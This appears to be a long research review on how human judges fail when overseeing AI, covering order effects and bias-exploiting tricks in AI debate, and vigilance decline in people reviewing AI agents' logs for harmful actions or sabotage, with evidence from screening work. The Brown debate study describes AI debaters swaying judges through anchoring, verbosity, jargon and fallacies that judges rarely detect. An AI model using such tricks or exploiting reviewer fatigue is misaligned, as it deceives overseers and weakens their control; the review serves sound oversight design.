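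In one experiment, 159 people read a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. About half estimated the probability of guilt after every piece. Their final estimates averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Order made no significant difference for the others, who read each side's four pieces together and gave one estimate after each side.

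In a second experiment, 93 people rated the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once. The final estimates were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that could be due to chance. Rating the last side's evidence one item at a time therefore seems to produce recency. But with only about 40 people per group, a smaller order effect in the other conditions could have gone undetected.

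The participants who rated every piece of evidence also said how likely that piece would be if the defendant were guilty and if innocent. Qiao and Lagnado put these answers into Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, and the results were close to the participants' own estimates. Bayes' rule gives the same final probability whatever order the evidence comes in. The participants therefore probably found the same evidence stronger when it came later, rather than combining the evidence badly.

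### Four tricks in a detective debate

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University (2026) studied these questions in AI debate. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The debaters took turns giving three speeches each: an account of the scene, then an accusation, then a rebuttal.

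The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a weakness in human judgment. The anchoring version kept returning to facts from the opening and built the whole case around them. The verbose version used more words and an extra supporting reason. A third version used logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options, and a fourth used professional-sounding jargon. The researchers used each technique for the true side in half of its debates and for the false side in the other half. Including the four unaltered originals, there were 68 debates.

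The analysis covers 369 people, who each read one debate and named the culprit. They earned $4.50 for about 15 minutes' work, plus 50 cents for a right answer. On average, a trick moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimated shifts were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None of the four is statistically significant alone, because only 72 to 76 people saw each trick. The interval for anchoring runs from −2.4 to 20.4 points, so although the study shows that the tricks work as a group, it doesn't show that anchoring works on its own.

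In the raw votes, the tricks seem to have helped only the second speaker. In debates without tricks, 71% of judges sided with the first speaker. That share was 67% when the first speaker used a trick and 50% when the second speaker did. Only 72 people judged the debates without tricks, so the lack of a benefit for first speakers may be due to chance.

Two features of the study's design affect how well the result generalizes. Liu and colleagues tested each rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept it only if it swayed at least one in the intended direction and none in the other. A random attempt at manipulation would probably work less well, although training a debater to win would also select for tricks that work. The researchers also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never objected to the trick. In a live debate the opponent could object, which is the protection debate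 is supposed to offer.

Judges rarely recognized the manipulation. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 30% could say afterwards which side was manipulative, and 11% could name the trick. 55% said they had noticed some bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an untouched debate. Judges who correctly identified the manipulative side voted for it less often than the others did (48% against 63%). They may have resisted the trick, or they may have been readier to call a side biased after voting against it. Either way, they were no better at finding the culprit, because the tricks had favored the correct answer half the time.

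The largest difference in the study was between speaking orders. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the untouched debates the figures were 75% and 32%. This pattern is consistent with strong primacy, but it could also reflect differences between the stories, because Liu and colleagues kept the speaking order fixed within each story. The true side spoke first in "Our Quarterback Is Missing" and "The Diamond Necklace", and second in "The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy" and "The Missing Briefcase".

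Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy on those four stories was 72%, 66%, 51% and 29%. The truth came first in the first two stories, which may have made them easier, but they may have been easier regardless of order. Judges seldom cited physical evidence in the last two, which suggests that those stories contained less of it. If order had no effect, the two stories with the truth first would still have the two highest accuracies one time in six. The reported p-value, below 0.001, doesn't solve this problem, because it is based on hundreds of people while the order varied across only four stories.

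### Why the findings on order disagree

Khan and colleagues found very little position bias in human judges who had read a debate. The bias was noticeably higher in people who saw only the question and the two possible answers, perhaps because they had little other information.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found a clear advantage for the second speaker, the reverse of the Brown result. They ran 290 debates for each of the six pairings of four AI models. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won far more often than would be expected by chance.

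The experiments differed in what the second debater had read before writing. Khan and colleagues had both debaters write their speeches for a round without seeing each other's, and randomised which answer came first, so position could affect the judge only through the order of reading. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the second debater read the first one's speech before writing its own. Over three rounds, the second debater could answer all three of its opponent's speeches, while the first could not answer the second's final speech. Kenton and colleagues expected the second speaker to gain for the same reason. Such a speaker may win by giving better replies, which would sway even a judge with perfect attention.

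Extra rounds reduce one part of the second speaker's advantage. In a ten-round debate, the second speaker can answer ten speeches and the first speaker nine, which is close to even, but the first speaker still can't answer the last speech.

The 2025 experiment also provides little evidence about human error. Its judge was an AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. Because these questions have no agreed answers, knowing who won doesn't tell us whether the judge was misled.

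In the Brown debates, the second speaker had the last word and still seemed to do worse. The human judges decided once, at the end of a short debate, and Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy under those conditions if the task was simple enough. The rules also barred new evidence from the rebuttals, so the last word was worth less than usual. But the four stories alone could explain the whole gap, and rerunning the debates on the same stories with the speaking order reversed would show whether they do. For now, Khan and colleagues' result is the better guide to how much reading order matters to people, and a designer should assume that an extra chance to reply is worth having.

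### Judges who already have a view

A judge's existing beliefs can also act as an anchor. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied it in people checking an AI system's answers. They recruited 106 freelancers for 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a starting probability, read a long answer by GPT-4, researched the question online and gave a final probability. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

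Both groups grew more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. The suggestions brought no overall advantage. Some of that confidence may have been reasonable, since a wrong answer can have real evidence in its favour. But the result is a reason not to treat time spent checking as a safeguard in itself. The participants knew GPT-4 was usually right, and no opponent argued for the other answer.

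Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed conversations from a 2022 experiment in which people used a chatbot to answer factual questions. People who ended with the right answer took an average of 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with the wrong one. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and talked longer about the ones they didn't before deferring to the chatbot, so the extra turns needn't have done any harm. On questions about long stories, where nobody could know the answer in advance, the number of turns made no significant difference.

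An opponent seems to help, since judges in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues became more accurate even after stating an initial answer. But 35 of the 54 who started with the wrong answer kept it. Judges with low initial confidence gained about four points more than confident ones, though this too could be chance. Because every judge stated an answer beforehand, we can't tell whether doing so made the 35 less likely to change theirs.

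A judge who must record a credence every round may feel obliged to defend an earlier one, such as 80%. The mock-trial results point to the opposite danger, because people who rated every item were swayed more by whatever came last. Those who gave a single estimate halfway through, after hearing one whole side, showed no sign of being committed to that side.

This suggests asking the judge for a credence once per round, after both sides have spoken. An experiment on debate judges could test this by having half of them record a credence only at the end. Dropping the credences altogether would make it impossible to tell whether the judge changed their mind at the last minute.

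### What a designer can change

The most complete remedy is to have both sides speak at once in every round. In a three-round debate, each side can then answer two speeches and neither alone has the last word, but every reply comes a round late. Making only the openings simultaneous, as Michael and colleagues did, still lets one side speak last. Either way, the two simultaneous speeches appear on the screen in some order, and software should randomise it.

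Swapping the order across judges is easy when the speeches are simultaneous, because half the judges can read the same transcript with the sides reversed. When the debaters take turns, the second speech answers the first, so the exchange wouldn't make sense in reverse and the debaters have to hold a new debate in the opposite order. Giving that debate to a different judge avoids the double reading load in Irving and colleagues' original suggestion.

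Swapping the order of the speeches spreads the errors evenly but doesn't remove them. If judges are right 80% of the time when the truth speaks last and 60% when it speaks first, they will be right 70% of the time on average with or without a balanced order. But swapping stops a model trained on the verdicts from earning rewards for its place in the order. If two judges who heard opposite orders disagree, the question may also need another look. For AI judges, Kenton and colleagues found that evaluating both orders made the preference for a position less variable but no smaller on average, so they considered random placement sufficient.

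Delaying the judge's commitment has almost no downside. An organisation can wait until both sides have spoken before asking for the judge's credence, and it can also hide which answer the AI system under review gave. Recchia and colleagues describe a judge who doesn't know which answer the system gave as the ideal case. Hiding it is impossible in a consultancy, because the only expert openly defends one answer.

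Drawing on work on courtroom judges, Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that have the judge assess each side's evidence, logic and answers to the other side before deciding. They did not test this. Just warning judges about bias looks unpromising, since people who said they were familiar with a trick fell for it as often as anyone else. A strict word limit is a more dependable defence against verbosity because it doesn't rely on the judge noticing anything.

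A checklist is more likely to help if it asks for specifics, such as each side's best piece of evidence and the opponent's answer to it. It shouldn't tell judges which sort of evidence to trust. In the Brown study, judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the rest, but nearly all of them had read one of the two easier stories. In "The Diamond Necklace", where heel marks in a carpet pointed to the thief, 85% of the judges who used physical evidence were right, against 25% of the others. In "Our Quarterback Is Missing", 63% of those who used it were right, against 76% of the others, so a rule drawn from the first story would not have helped judges of the second.

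## Limiting time on task: what vigilance experiments show

A fairer speaking order won't help a judge who has worked too long. Most of the laboratory evidence on this problem concerns the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch for them.

### Mackworth's clock

The British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, and in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study the problem (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He built a dull laboratory version of the job, in which a volunteer watched a pointer move round a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second (Shalev, *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*). The pointer made about 1,200 movements in 20 minutes, and the volunteer had to report the 12 that skipped a step.

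Mackworth reported in 1948 that detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Volunteers who rested for 30 minutes after their first half hour recovered fully.

The now standard estimate is that this decline typically comes within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* (Kamrud, Borghetti and colleagues, 2021) repeats these figures. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972), which pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals, gives similar ones, but the figures are less certain than they appear.

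Few of those studies had measured how well people detected the signal when fresh, so Teichner used the best score from the first half hour as each study's starting level. He drew curves through the data by eye and smoothed them into a single family. On the smoothed curves, half the loss has occurred by 15 minutes and almost all of it by 35. Using the best early score as the baseline exaggerates the decline, because a lucky stretch counts as normal performance. Many experimenters had also reported scores only for every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, so there is little data on performance at minute 15.

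The same curves show an average total loss of only about 10 percentage points. About as many studies found larger losses as smaller ones, and the tasks with the largest losses tended to require constant eye movement. The largest losses occurred when people watched a continuously sweeping clock hand for occasional pauses, a task Teichner left out of the curves. Those losses were mostly modest when the pauses lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds, but very large when the pauses were shorter.

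Some tasks produce a decline much sooner. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes one in which people watch a stream of pictures for any that stay up for 1.12 seconds instead of 0.8. Detections drop within three minutes. Hemmerich and colleagues say that the usual curve of decline describes groups, and that individuals rarely follow it. So 15 and 35 minutes are reasonable starting points for planning a watch, but we can't tell from them how long a particular person can last.

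### Unable to tell, or unwilling to say

Detections can fall for quite different reasons. Suppose a reviewer is looking for harmful actions in the activity log of an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own. At first the reviewer flags 80% of the harmful actions (hits) and 5% of the harmless ones (false alarms). An hour later, the hit rate has fallen to 65%.

In signal detection theory, each action gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions from harmless actions form a bell curve, and those from harmful actions form another one, further up the scale and partly overlapping the first. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the reviewer flags an action. Researchers work out sensitivity from the two rates:

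d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. For 80% and 5%, z is 0.842 and −1.645, so d' is 2.49. The table shows three ways hits could then fall to 65%.

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | Criterion (standard deviations above the average harmless action) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 1.64 |
| Later, if the reviewer has become stricter | 65% | 2% | 2.44 | 2.05 |
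| Later, if the reviewer has become less sensitive | 65% | 5% | 2.03 | 1.64 |
| Later, if the reviewer skips 19% of the log | 65% | 4% | 2.13 | 1.74 |

If false alarms fall to 2%, d' barely changes. The reviewer can still tell harmful actions from harmless ones but needs more evidence before flagging anything. If false alarms stay at 5%, d' drops to 2.03, and the reviewer has become worse at telling them apart.

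A reviewer who has become too reluctant to flag actions needs encouragement to flag more freely. Catching 80% of harmful actions again would raise false alarms to only about 5.5% of harmless ones, close to the original 5%. An organisation could try penalising misses more than false alarms, or sending doubtful cases to a colleague so that flagging one feels less drastic. If the reviewer's sensitivity has fallen instead, getting back to 80% by flagging more freely would raise false alarms to about 11.7%, so a rest, a slower pace or a clearer display would be a better remedy.

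The last row describes a reviewer who stops reading part of the time. This reviewer judges the records they do read as well as before, but their calculated sensitivity is lower and their criterion slightly stricter. Flagging more readily or making the display clearer doesn't help with records the reviewer never read. Requiring an answer for every record would at least reveal some of those they skipped.

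### The dispute over sensitivity

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces more than 60 years of argument over whether people become stricter about reporting a target over time or less able to detect one. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory reported that people became stricter while d', a measure of sensitivity, held steady. In the same year, J. Mackworth and Taylor had volunteers watch a moving clock hand for brief pauses and found that d' fell. Broadbent and Gregory's case had a weakness, since their volunteers had not detected fewer targets as time went on. But in their 1965 follow-up, with a flash every 3.5 seconds, d' again showed no sign of falling.

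The speed of the task seemed to explain the disagreement. J. Mackworth later asked people to spot occasional brighter flashes, and their sensitivity (d') fell only when the ordinary flashes came in quick succession. In 1979, Parasuraman found that memory mattered too. Listeners who had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual lost sensitivity at 30 sounds a minute but not at 15. Listeners who had to pick out a tone inside a burst of noise, with nothing to remember, kept their sensitivity at both speeds. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, so people became less willing to report a signal even when their sensitivity held steady.

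In 1995, See and colleagues contradicted this rule by pooling 138 conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity declined in the vast majority of conditions, including slow tasks that made no demand on memory. The average effect was 0.71, measured as the drop from the first period to the last divided by an estimate of random variation. Speed still mattered, but its effect depended on whether people had to compare targets with something remembered, and on whether the targets were physical differences, such as brightness, or symbols, such as digits.

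In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that such losses in sensitivity (d') could be an illusion. People in vigilance experiments often raise so few false alarms that a stricter criterion can't lower the rate much further. It lowers mainly the hit rate, and the calculated d' falls as a result. To test this, the researchers asked people to watch a stream of words for names of four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. d' fell over time when it was calculated from all responses, but held steady when the researchers compared only the targets with these lures. The criterion still became stricter in that comparison.

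Fraulini and colleagues (2017) defended the older view in their reply, *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson, Besner and Smilek ignored large parts of the literature.

Newer experiments avoid this problem by varying how obvious the target is. People who miss even obvious targets have probably stopped paying attention, while people who have lost sensitivity get worse at judging close cases. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) found evidence of a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses in 99 young adults. Later evidence has pointed to causes other than lower sensitivity. When other researchers applied the method to a large existing dataset, an apparent loss of sensitivity was better explained by lapses. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*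 (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026) traced the decline to the criterion, lapses and guessing. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of task.

A stricter criterion doesn't explain every result. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026), false alarms rose slightly as hits fell, whereas a stricter criterion would have lowered both. Guessing during lapses might explain this, but so might a real loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think it unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss in every vigilance task, and that seems right. Late in a long watch, a reviewer is probably flagging too little and sometimes not looking, and may also be less able to tell harmful actions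 from harmless ones if the records go by quickly. An organisation that counts only the reviewer's hits can't tell which of these problems is causing the misses.

### Why detection falls

According to the resource-depletion theory, watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental supply faster than the brain can restore it. Performance should therefore decline more steeply on harder tasks, and rest should restore it. Feedback might make people try harder throughout the watch, but it shouldn't stop the decline.

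Underload theories attribute lapses in attention to boredom. Too little happens, so people begin to respond mindlessly or drift into their own thoughts. On this view, a more varied task should hold attention better, even if it is harder.

According to a third group of theories, performance declines because the effort stops seeming worthwhile after a while, even though the supply never runs low. People keep weighing the task against other things they could be thinking about, often without noticing. If this is right, rewards, interest or feedback could keep performance steady without rest.

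There is evidence for all of these. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which harder tasks led to steeper declines, and others in which people did worse because the task demanded too little. In one study, performance held up only at a medium level of demand, though later work has not always reproduced this. Rewards help, but in one experiment they helped only briefly. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude in *Advances in vigilance research* that no single theory accounts for the whole decline.

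The link between declining vigilance and mind-wandering is fairly well established. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) gave 310 students a ten-minute task in which they pressed a key for every digit except 3, and interrupted them 15 times to ask where their attention was. An accuracy score fell by about 7% between the first third of the task and the last. Reported mind-wandering rose from 1.4 to 1.8 on a five-point scale, and students with larger increases tended to lose more accuracy (r = −0.48). More motivated students reported a smaller rise in mind-wandering, but their accuracy did not decline significantly less. The study can't show which came first, since someone who is doing badly may also give up and think about something else.

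Part of the decline may come from how people are trained rather than from tiredness or boredom. Experimenters usually give people a short practice session with far more targets than the real watch contains. People therefore start the watch expecting too many targets and report them too readily, then become stricter as they learn how rare targets are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supports this as a major reason for the shift in criterion. An organisation that trains its reviewers on logs full of harmful actions should expect their detection rate to fall in the first hour of real work, even if they are well rested, and longer breaks would not restore it.

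### Breaks, feedback and encouragement

Mackworth's half-hour break is the best-known remedy, but much shorter breaks can work. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which volunteers watched a clock for double steps while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they missed more targets and reacted more slowly as time passed. Thirty-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both effects and took up about a tenth of the working time.

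A short pause does not always stop performance from declining. Robison and colleagues had students watch characters that flashed up for 40 milliseconds, about one a second, and press a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. After every 90 characters, all the students got a ten-second pause, and half also saw their accuracy for that block. Among 595 students who did this for nine minutes, sensitivity (d') fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and 0.03 with it. Both groups had the same pauses, so the feedback must have made the difference. In a second experiment, with 99 students and 18 minutes of the task, d' fell by about 0.12 per block without feedback and about 0.06 with it.

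Those results count against simple depletion, because seeing a score doesn't restore a depleted resource. But the third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no benefit from feedback. These students did better at the task from the start and scored higher on reasoning tests. When Robison and colleagues combined the data, they found that feedback had helped people with low reasoning scores most and those with the highest scores hardly at all. They looked for this pattern only after the third experiment had shown no benefit, and the laboratories differed in other ways, so the pattern needs to be tested again.

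Feedback can help even when it is inaccurate. In several older studies, people who saw made-up scores also did better. Asking people to rate their own performance has reduced the decline too, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from making them think about how they are doing. That is useful for oversight, where nobody knows the right answer to most real cases. Reviewers can rate their own performance every ten minutes without an answer key, whereas true scores require seeding the real work with cases whose answers are known.

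Accounts of Mackworth's experiments disagree about whether urging people to try harder helps. Klein and Feltmate say that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Shalev describes volunteers who waited for a telephone message that came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them perform worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when it came. The ringing may have helped more than the message, and Klein and Feltmate list a telephone call among the interruptions that helped. Other volunteers were told to be on high alert when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, and this made no difference. So there is little reason to think that an instruction to stay alert will keep a reviewer alert an hour later.

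Mackworth's other remedies, according to Noyes, included shorter working periods and, in the short term, amphetamines. Employers can copy the first of these.

### From the dial to the argument

Scanning an agent's activity log is much like watching Mackworth's clock. Nearly every record is harmless, the reviewer has nothing to do most of the time, and a miss goes unnoticed. A debate judge, by contrast, has something to decide or ask at the end of every round, and an opposing debater is there to catch what the judge misses.

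The text of a debate also stays available, so a judge can scroll back after a lapse, unlike the students watching for a 40-millisecond zero. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline when a target remains in view, and in the sweeping-hand experiments, targets that lasted longer were much easier to keep catching. Hemmerich and colleagues also report that people do better when they control the pace, as readers normally do.

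Even for logs, the experiments with dials and flashes may overstate the problem, because a reviewer has to interpret the records as well as see them. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley tested a task that requires interpretation in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. They told 180 people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, a new display showed four numbers, one for the activity on each of four servers. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, both with a standard deviation of 20, and one display in five was malicious. A single number was unreliable, so people had to estimate the average of all four.

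After 12 minutes the hit rate had fallen by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. A statistical model of the responses suggested that people were not paying attention to 7% of the displays by then, up from 5% at the start, but had become slightly better at estimating the averages when they did pay attention. The two changes roughly cancelled out. This is encouraging for tasks that depend on judgment, but a 12-minute test is weak evidence about the second hour, and harmful actions in a real log should be far rarer than one in five. Earlier experiments with digits and other symbols gave inconsistent results, ranging from clear declines to improvement over time.

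Some researchers doubt that the vigilance decrement matters much outside the laboratory. Hancock has argued that it arises because experimenters make people do a pointless monitoring task they would never choose. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that performance declines similarly in drivers supervising automated cars and in people doing surveillance and military monitoring. A hired log reviewer has more at stake than a student earning course credit, but like the student, didn't choose the material to monitor.

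A sensible default for reviewing logs is a limit of about 30 minutes before a change of task or a proper break, with a short pause every five or ten minutes. Records should stay on screen until the reviewer moves on, and each record or small batch should require an answer. These changes make the work less like watching a dial, so they may help more than shortening the session by a few minutes. They also make it possible to count false alarms and to tell whether a reviewer who is catching fewer problems has become stricter about what to flag or has stopped looking.

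Searching a very long transcript for a single false quotation is more like reviewing logs than questioning two debaters, so the precautions for log reviewers make sense there too. For ordinary debates, the vigilance experiments don't support any particular time limit. Keeping a debate short would not by itself protect the judge, since students lost accuracy within ten minutes on tasks that gave them almost nothing to think about. A debate judge has plenty to think about, though after several hours that may also become a problem. Radiologists and airport screeners, who decide case after case for much of a working day, are a better guide to that problem than volunteers watching a clock.

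## Planning a day of judging: evidence from long working sessions

In England, two specialists separately examine each woman's screening mammograms (X-rays of the breasts) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Fewer than one woman in a hundred turns out to have cancer. Each specialist, or reader, examines the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year, usually in batches of several dozen without a break. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for a trial of this work, describes it as "highly skilled, pressurised and repetitive, but frequently intellectually nonchallenging". If long sessions of judging make trained people miss rare and important things, the effect should appear in this work.

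### Two hours of mammograms

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, looked for a decline by changing the order in which the two readers worked. Both readers normally go through a batch in the same order, so if their attention fades, the women at the end get two tired readers. In about half the batches, chosen at random, one reader worked backwards, so the women at each end had one fresh reader.

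The trial covered about 1.2 million women, 46 screening centres and 360 readers. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order. Given the margin of error, working in opposite orders might find at most about four more cancers per 10,000 women.

Individual readers were also about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th woman as in the first. Reading 40 women's scans takes 20 to 30 minutes, by which time most of the decline usually seen in laboratory studies would have happened. Detection did not drop later in the day either. Readers found cancer in 0.85% of women in batches that were the first of the day for both readers, and in 0.85% in later batches. This comparison is weaker evidence because time of day was not randomized.

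In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) followed readers through the cases of as many as 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. They could do this because many readers went straight from one batch to the next. Reading 200 cases took most readers over two hours. Cancer detection didn't fall significantly over that stretch, but readers recalled fewer women and worked faster.

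| Women examined since the last break | Share recalled for tests | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.66% | 74 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 61 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55 seconds |

The readers became stricter about what counted as suspicious as a stretch went on. At the start they recalled women on slight signs, so being stricter mainly reduced false alarms. The same change appeared whichever end of the batch a reader started from, so harder cases at the beginning can't explain it.

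The lack of a significant fall in detection does not rule out a moderate one. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimate that the odds of detecting a cancer change by a factor of 0.998 for every five women, which compounds to a fall of about 8% over 200 women. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%.

In an earlier study of 148 Norwegian radiologists and 610,104 women, correct detections did fall slightly over the first 100 cases, by 0.2 per 1,000 women (5%), and false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 (19%). Something other than time on task might have caused these declines, such as radiologists putting difficult cases aside for later. But the English estimate for 100 women works out at a fall of about 4%, so the two studies agree better than their conclusions suggest.

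In the Norwegian data, readers avoided about 50 false alarms for each cancer they no longer caught. The value of that trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An organisation reviewing an AI agent's actions might accept 50 needless queries to catch one act of sabotage, and it would then want to keep its reviewers from becoming more reluctant to flag actions.

Breaks partly reversed the change. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and an average of 4.7% when they restarted after a break of at least 20 minutes. Because the extra recalls didn't lead to significantly more cancers being detected, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers work through up to 200 women without a break if they wish, and take breaks when they choose. For reviewers who flag too little, the rise in recalls after a break is a reason to schedule breaks.

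### Twenty minutes at the airport scanner

Official limits on this kind of work are much shorter than two hours. English guidance on cervical screening called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes. European rules let airport staff examine X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes before they rest for ten minutes or do another job. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) could cite only an airport security expert on the origin of the European limit. The expert believed it came from vigilance research, not from studies of X-ray screening.

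They then tested longer stints at an international airport for four months. Their analysis covers screeners randomly assigned to two groups, with 22 who could work for up to 60 minutes and 19 who kept to about 20. They measured how often each screener detected a threat by using software that inserted images of prohibited items into the X-rays of real bags.

Screeners in the 60-minute group worked for 35 minutes at a time on average and detected 85.5% of the seeded threats, compared with 85.7% in the other group. Within the longer stints, the hit rate declined only when screeners checked bags quickly. Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern in 2016, in stints of up to 30 minutes. When screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so they missed about twice as many threats as at the start.

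Screeners decided faster as a stint went on, whatever the pace. Buser and colleagues suggest that they do this to save effort, and that it makes them miss more when the pace is already high. A limit on working hours would therefore not be enough to protect a debate judge. A judge with 20 sessions waiting may skim the last ten, but would have no need to with only ten sessions in the same hours. It makes sense to limit sessions per hour as well.

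The screeners' sense of fatigue was a poor guide to their performance. In a survey after the trial, 15 members of the 60-minute group said on average that it became difficult to continue after 39 minutes and that the best length would be 32 minutes. Yet in questionnaires during the trial, this group reported more engagement than the 20-minute group and no more distress or worry. In an earlier simulation by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), professional screeners worked for an hour either with or without breaks. Those without breaks reported more distress, but performance didn't decline in either group. A judge who asks for a break should get one, but the request isn't a reason to discard the judge's last few verdicts.

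The airport trial may be biased because members of the 60-minute group could stop whenever they felt tired, so the data for minute 50 come from people who were still willing to continue. Screeners gave a reason of their own for stopping in only 129 of 1,170 stints, which suggests that the bias is small, though they seem not to have recorded a reason every time. The result supports letting people work for up to an hour if they want to, but it doesn't show that a supervisor could make everyone work that long.

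Differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as time on task, pace, time of day and date combined. An organisation with a fixed budget may gain more from finding out which of its judges are good than from changing everyone's hours by ten minutes.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

The screening studies are about finding rare things. Decision fatigue is the broader claim that making many decisions of any kind wears people down and makes their later decisions worse.

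The best-known evidence is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), an analysis of 1,112 rulings by eight judges on two Israeli parole boards. Each judge heard 14 to 35 requests a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped for a morning snack and for lunch. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of each stretch to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. Refusals left things as they were and took less time (5.2 minutes on average, against 7.4 for favourable rulings), so Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges were falling back on the easier option.

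They also tried to separate the number of decisions from the time spent by putting both into one analysis. Only the number of earlier cases mattered, which they take as a hint that people tire from deciding rather than from the time spent. But the two were so closely correlated (r = 0.72) that the data can't show which one is responsible.

Danziger and colleagues' conclusion depends on strong cases being as likely to come late as early. They say that cases were heard in the order in which the prisoners' lawyers arrived, but this doesn't cover prisoners who had no lawyer. In a published reply, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard reported that these prisoners usually went last before a break and were less likely to win. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

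A judge who never tires could also produce such a drop in favourable rulings by planning ahead. In 2016, the psychologist Andreas Glöckner simulated judges who avoid starting a case that looks long just before a break. Because favourable rulings take longer, they became scarce at the end of each session.

A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a refusal takes exactly five minutes and a favourable ruling seven, and the judge takes a break after 35 minutes, postponing any case that won't fit. Five cases always fit, but a seventh fits only if all seven are refusals, so a seventh case is always refused, however fresh the judge is. According to Danziger and colleagues, the real judges knew nothing about the next case in advance, which would have made such planning difficult.

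The fall to almost zero is also less dramatic than it looks on a graph. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* points out that the judges took breaks after different numbers of cases, so the last points are based on few rulings, and that on most days the rate didn't quite reach zero.

Researchers have since reported similar patterns in other jobs. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 studies, including one on 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts. The analysts became less accurate when they issued many forecasts in a day. That study is especially relevant to oversight because it compares each judgment with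 the actual result, whereas a rise in prescriptions doesn't by itself show that decisions got worse. However, the analysts may have left the companies they cared least about until last, which could cause the same drop in accuracy without fatigue.

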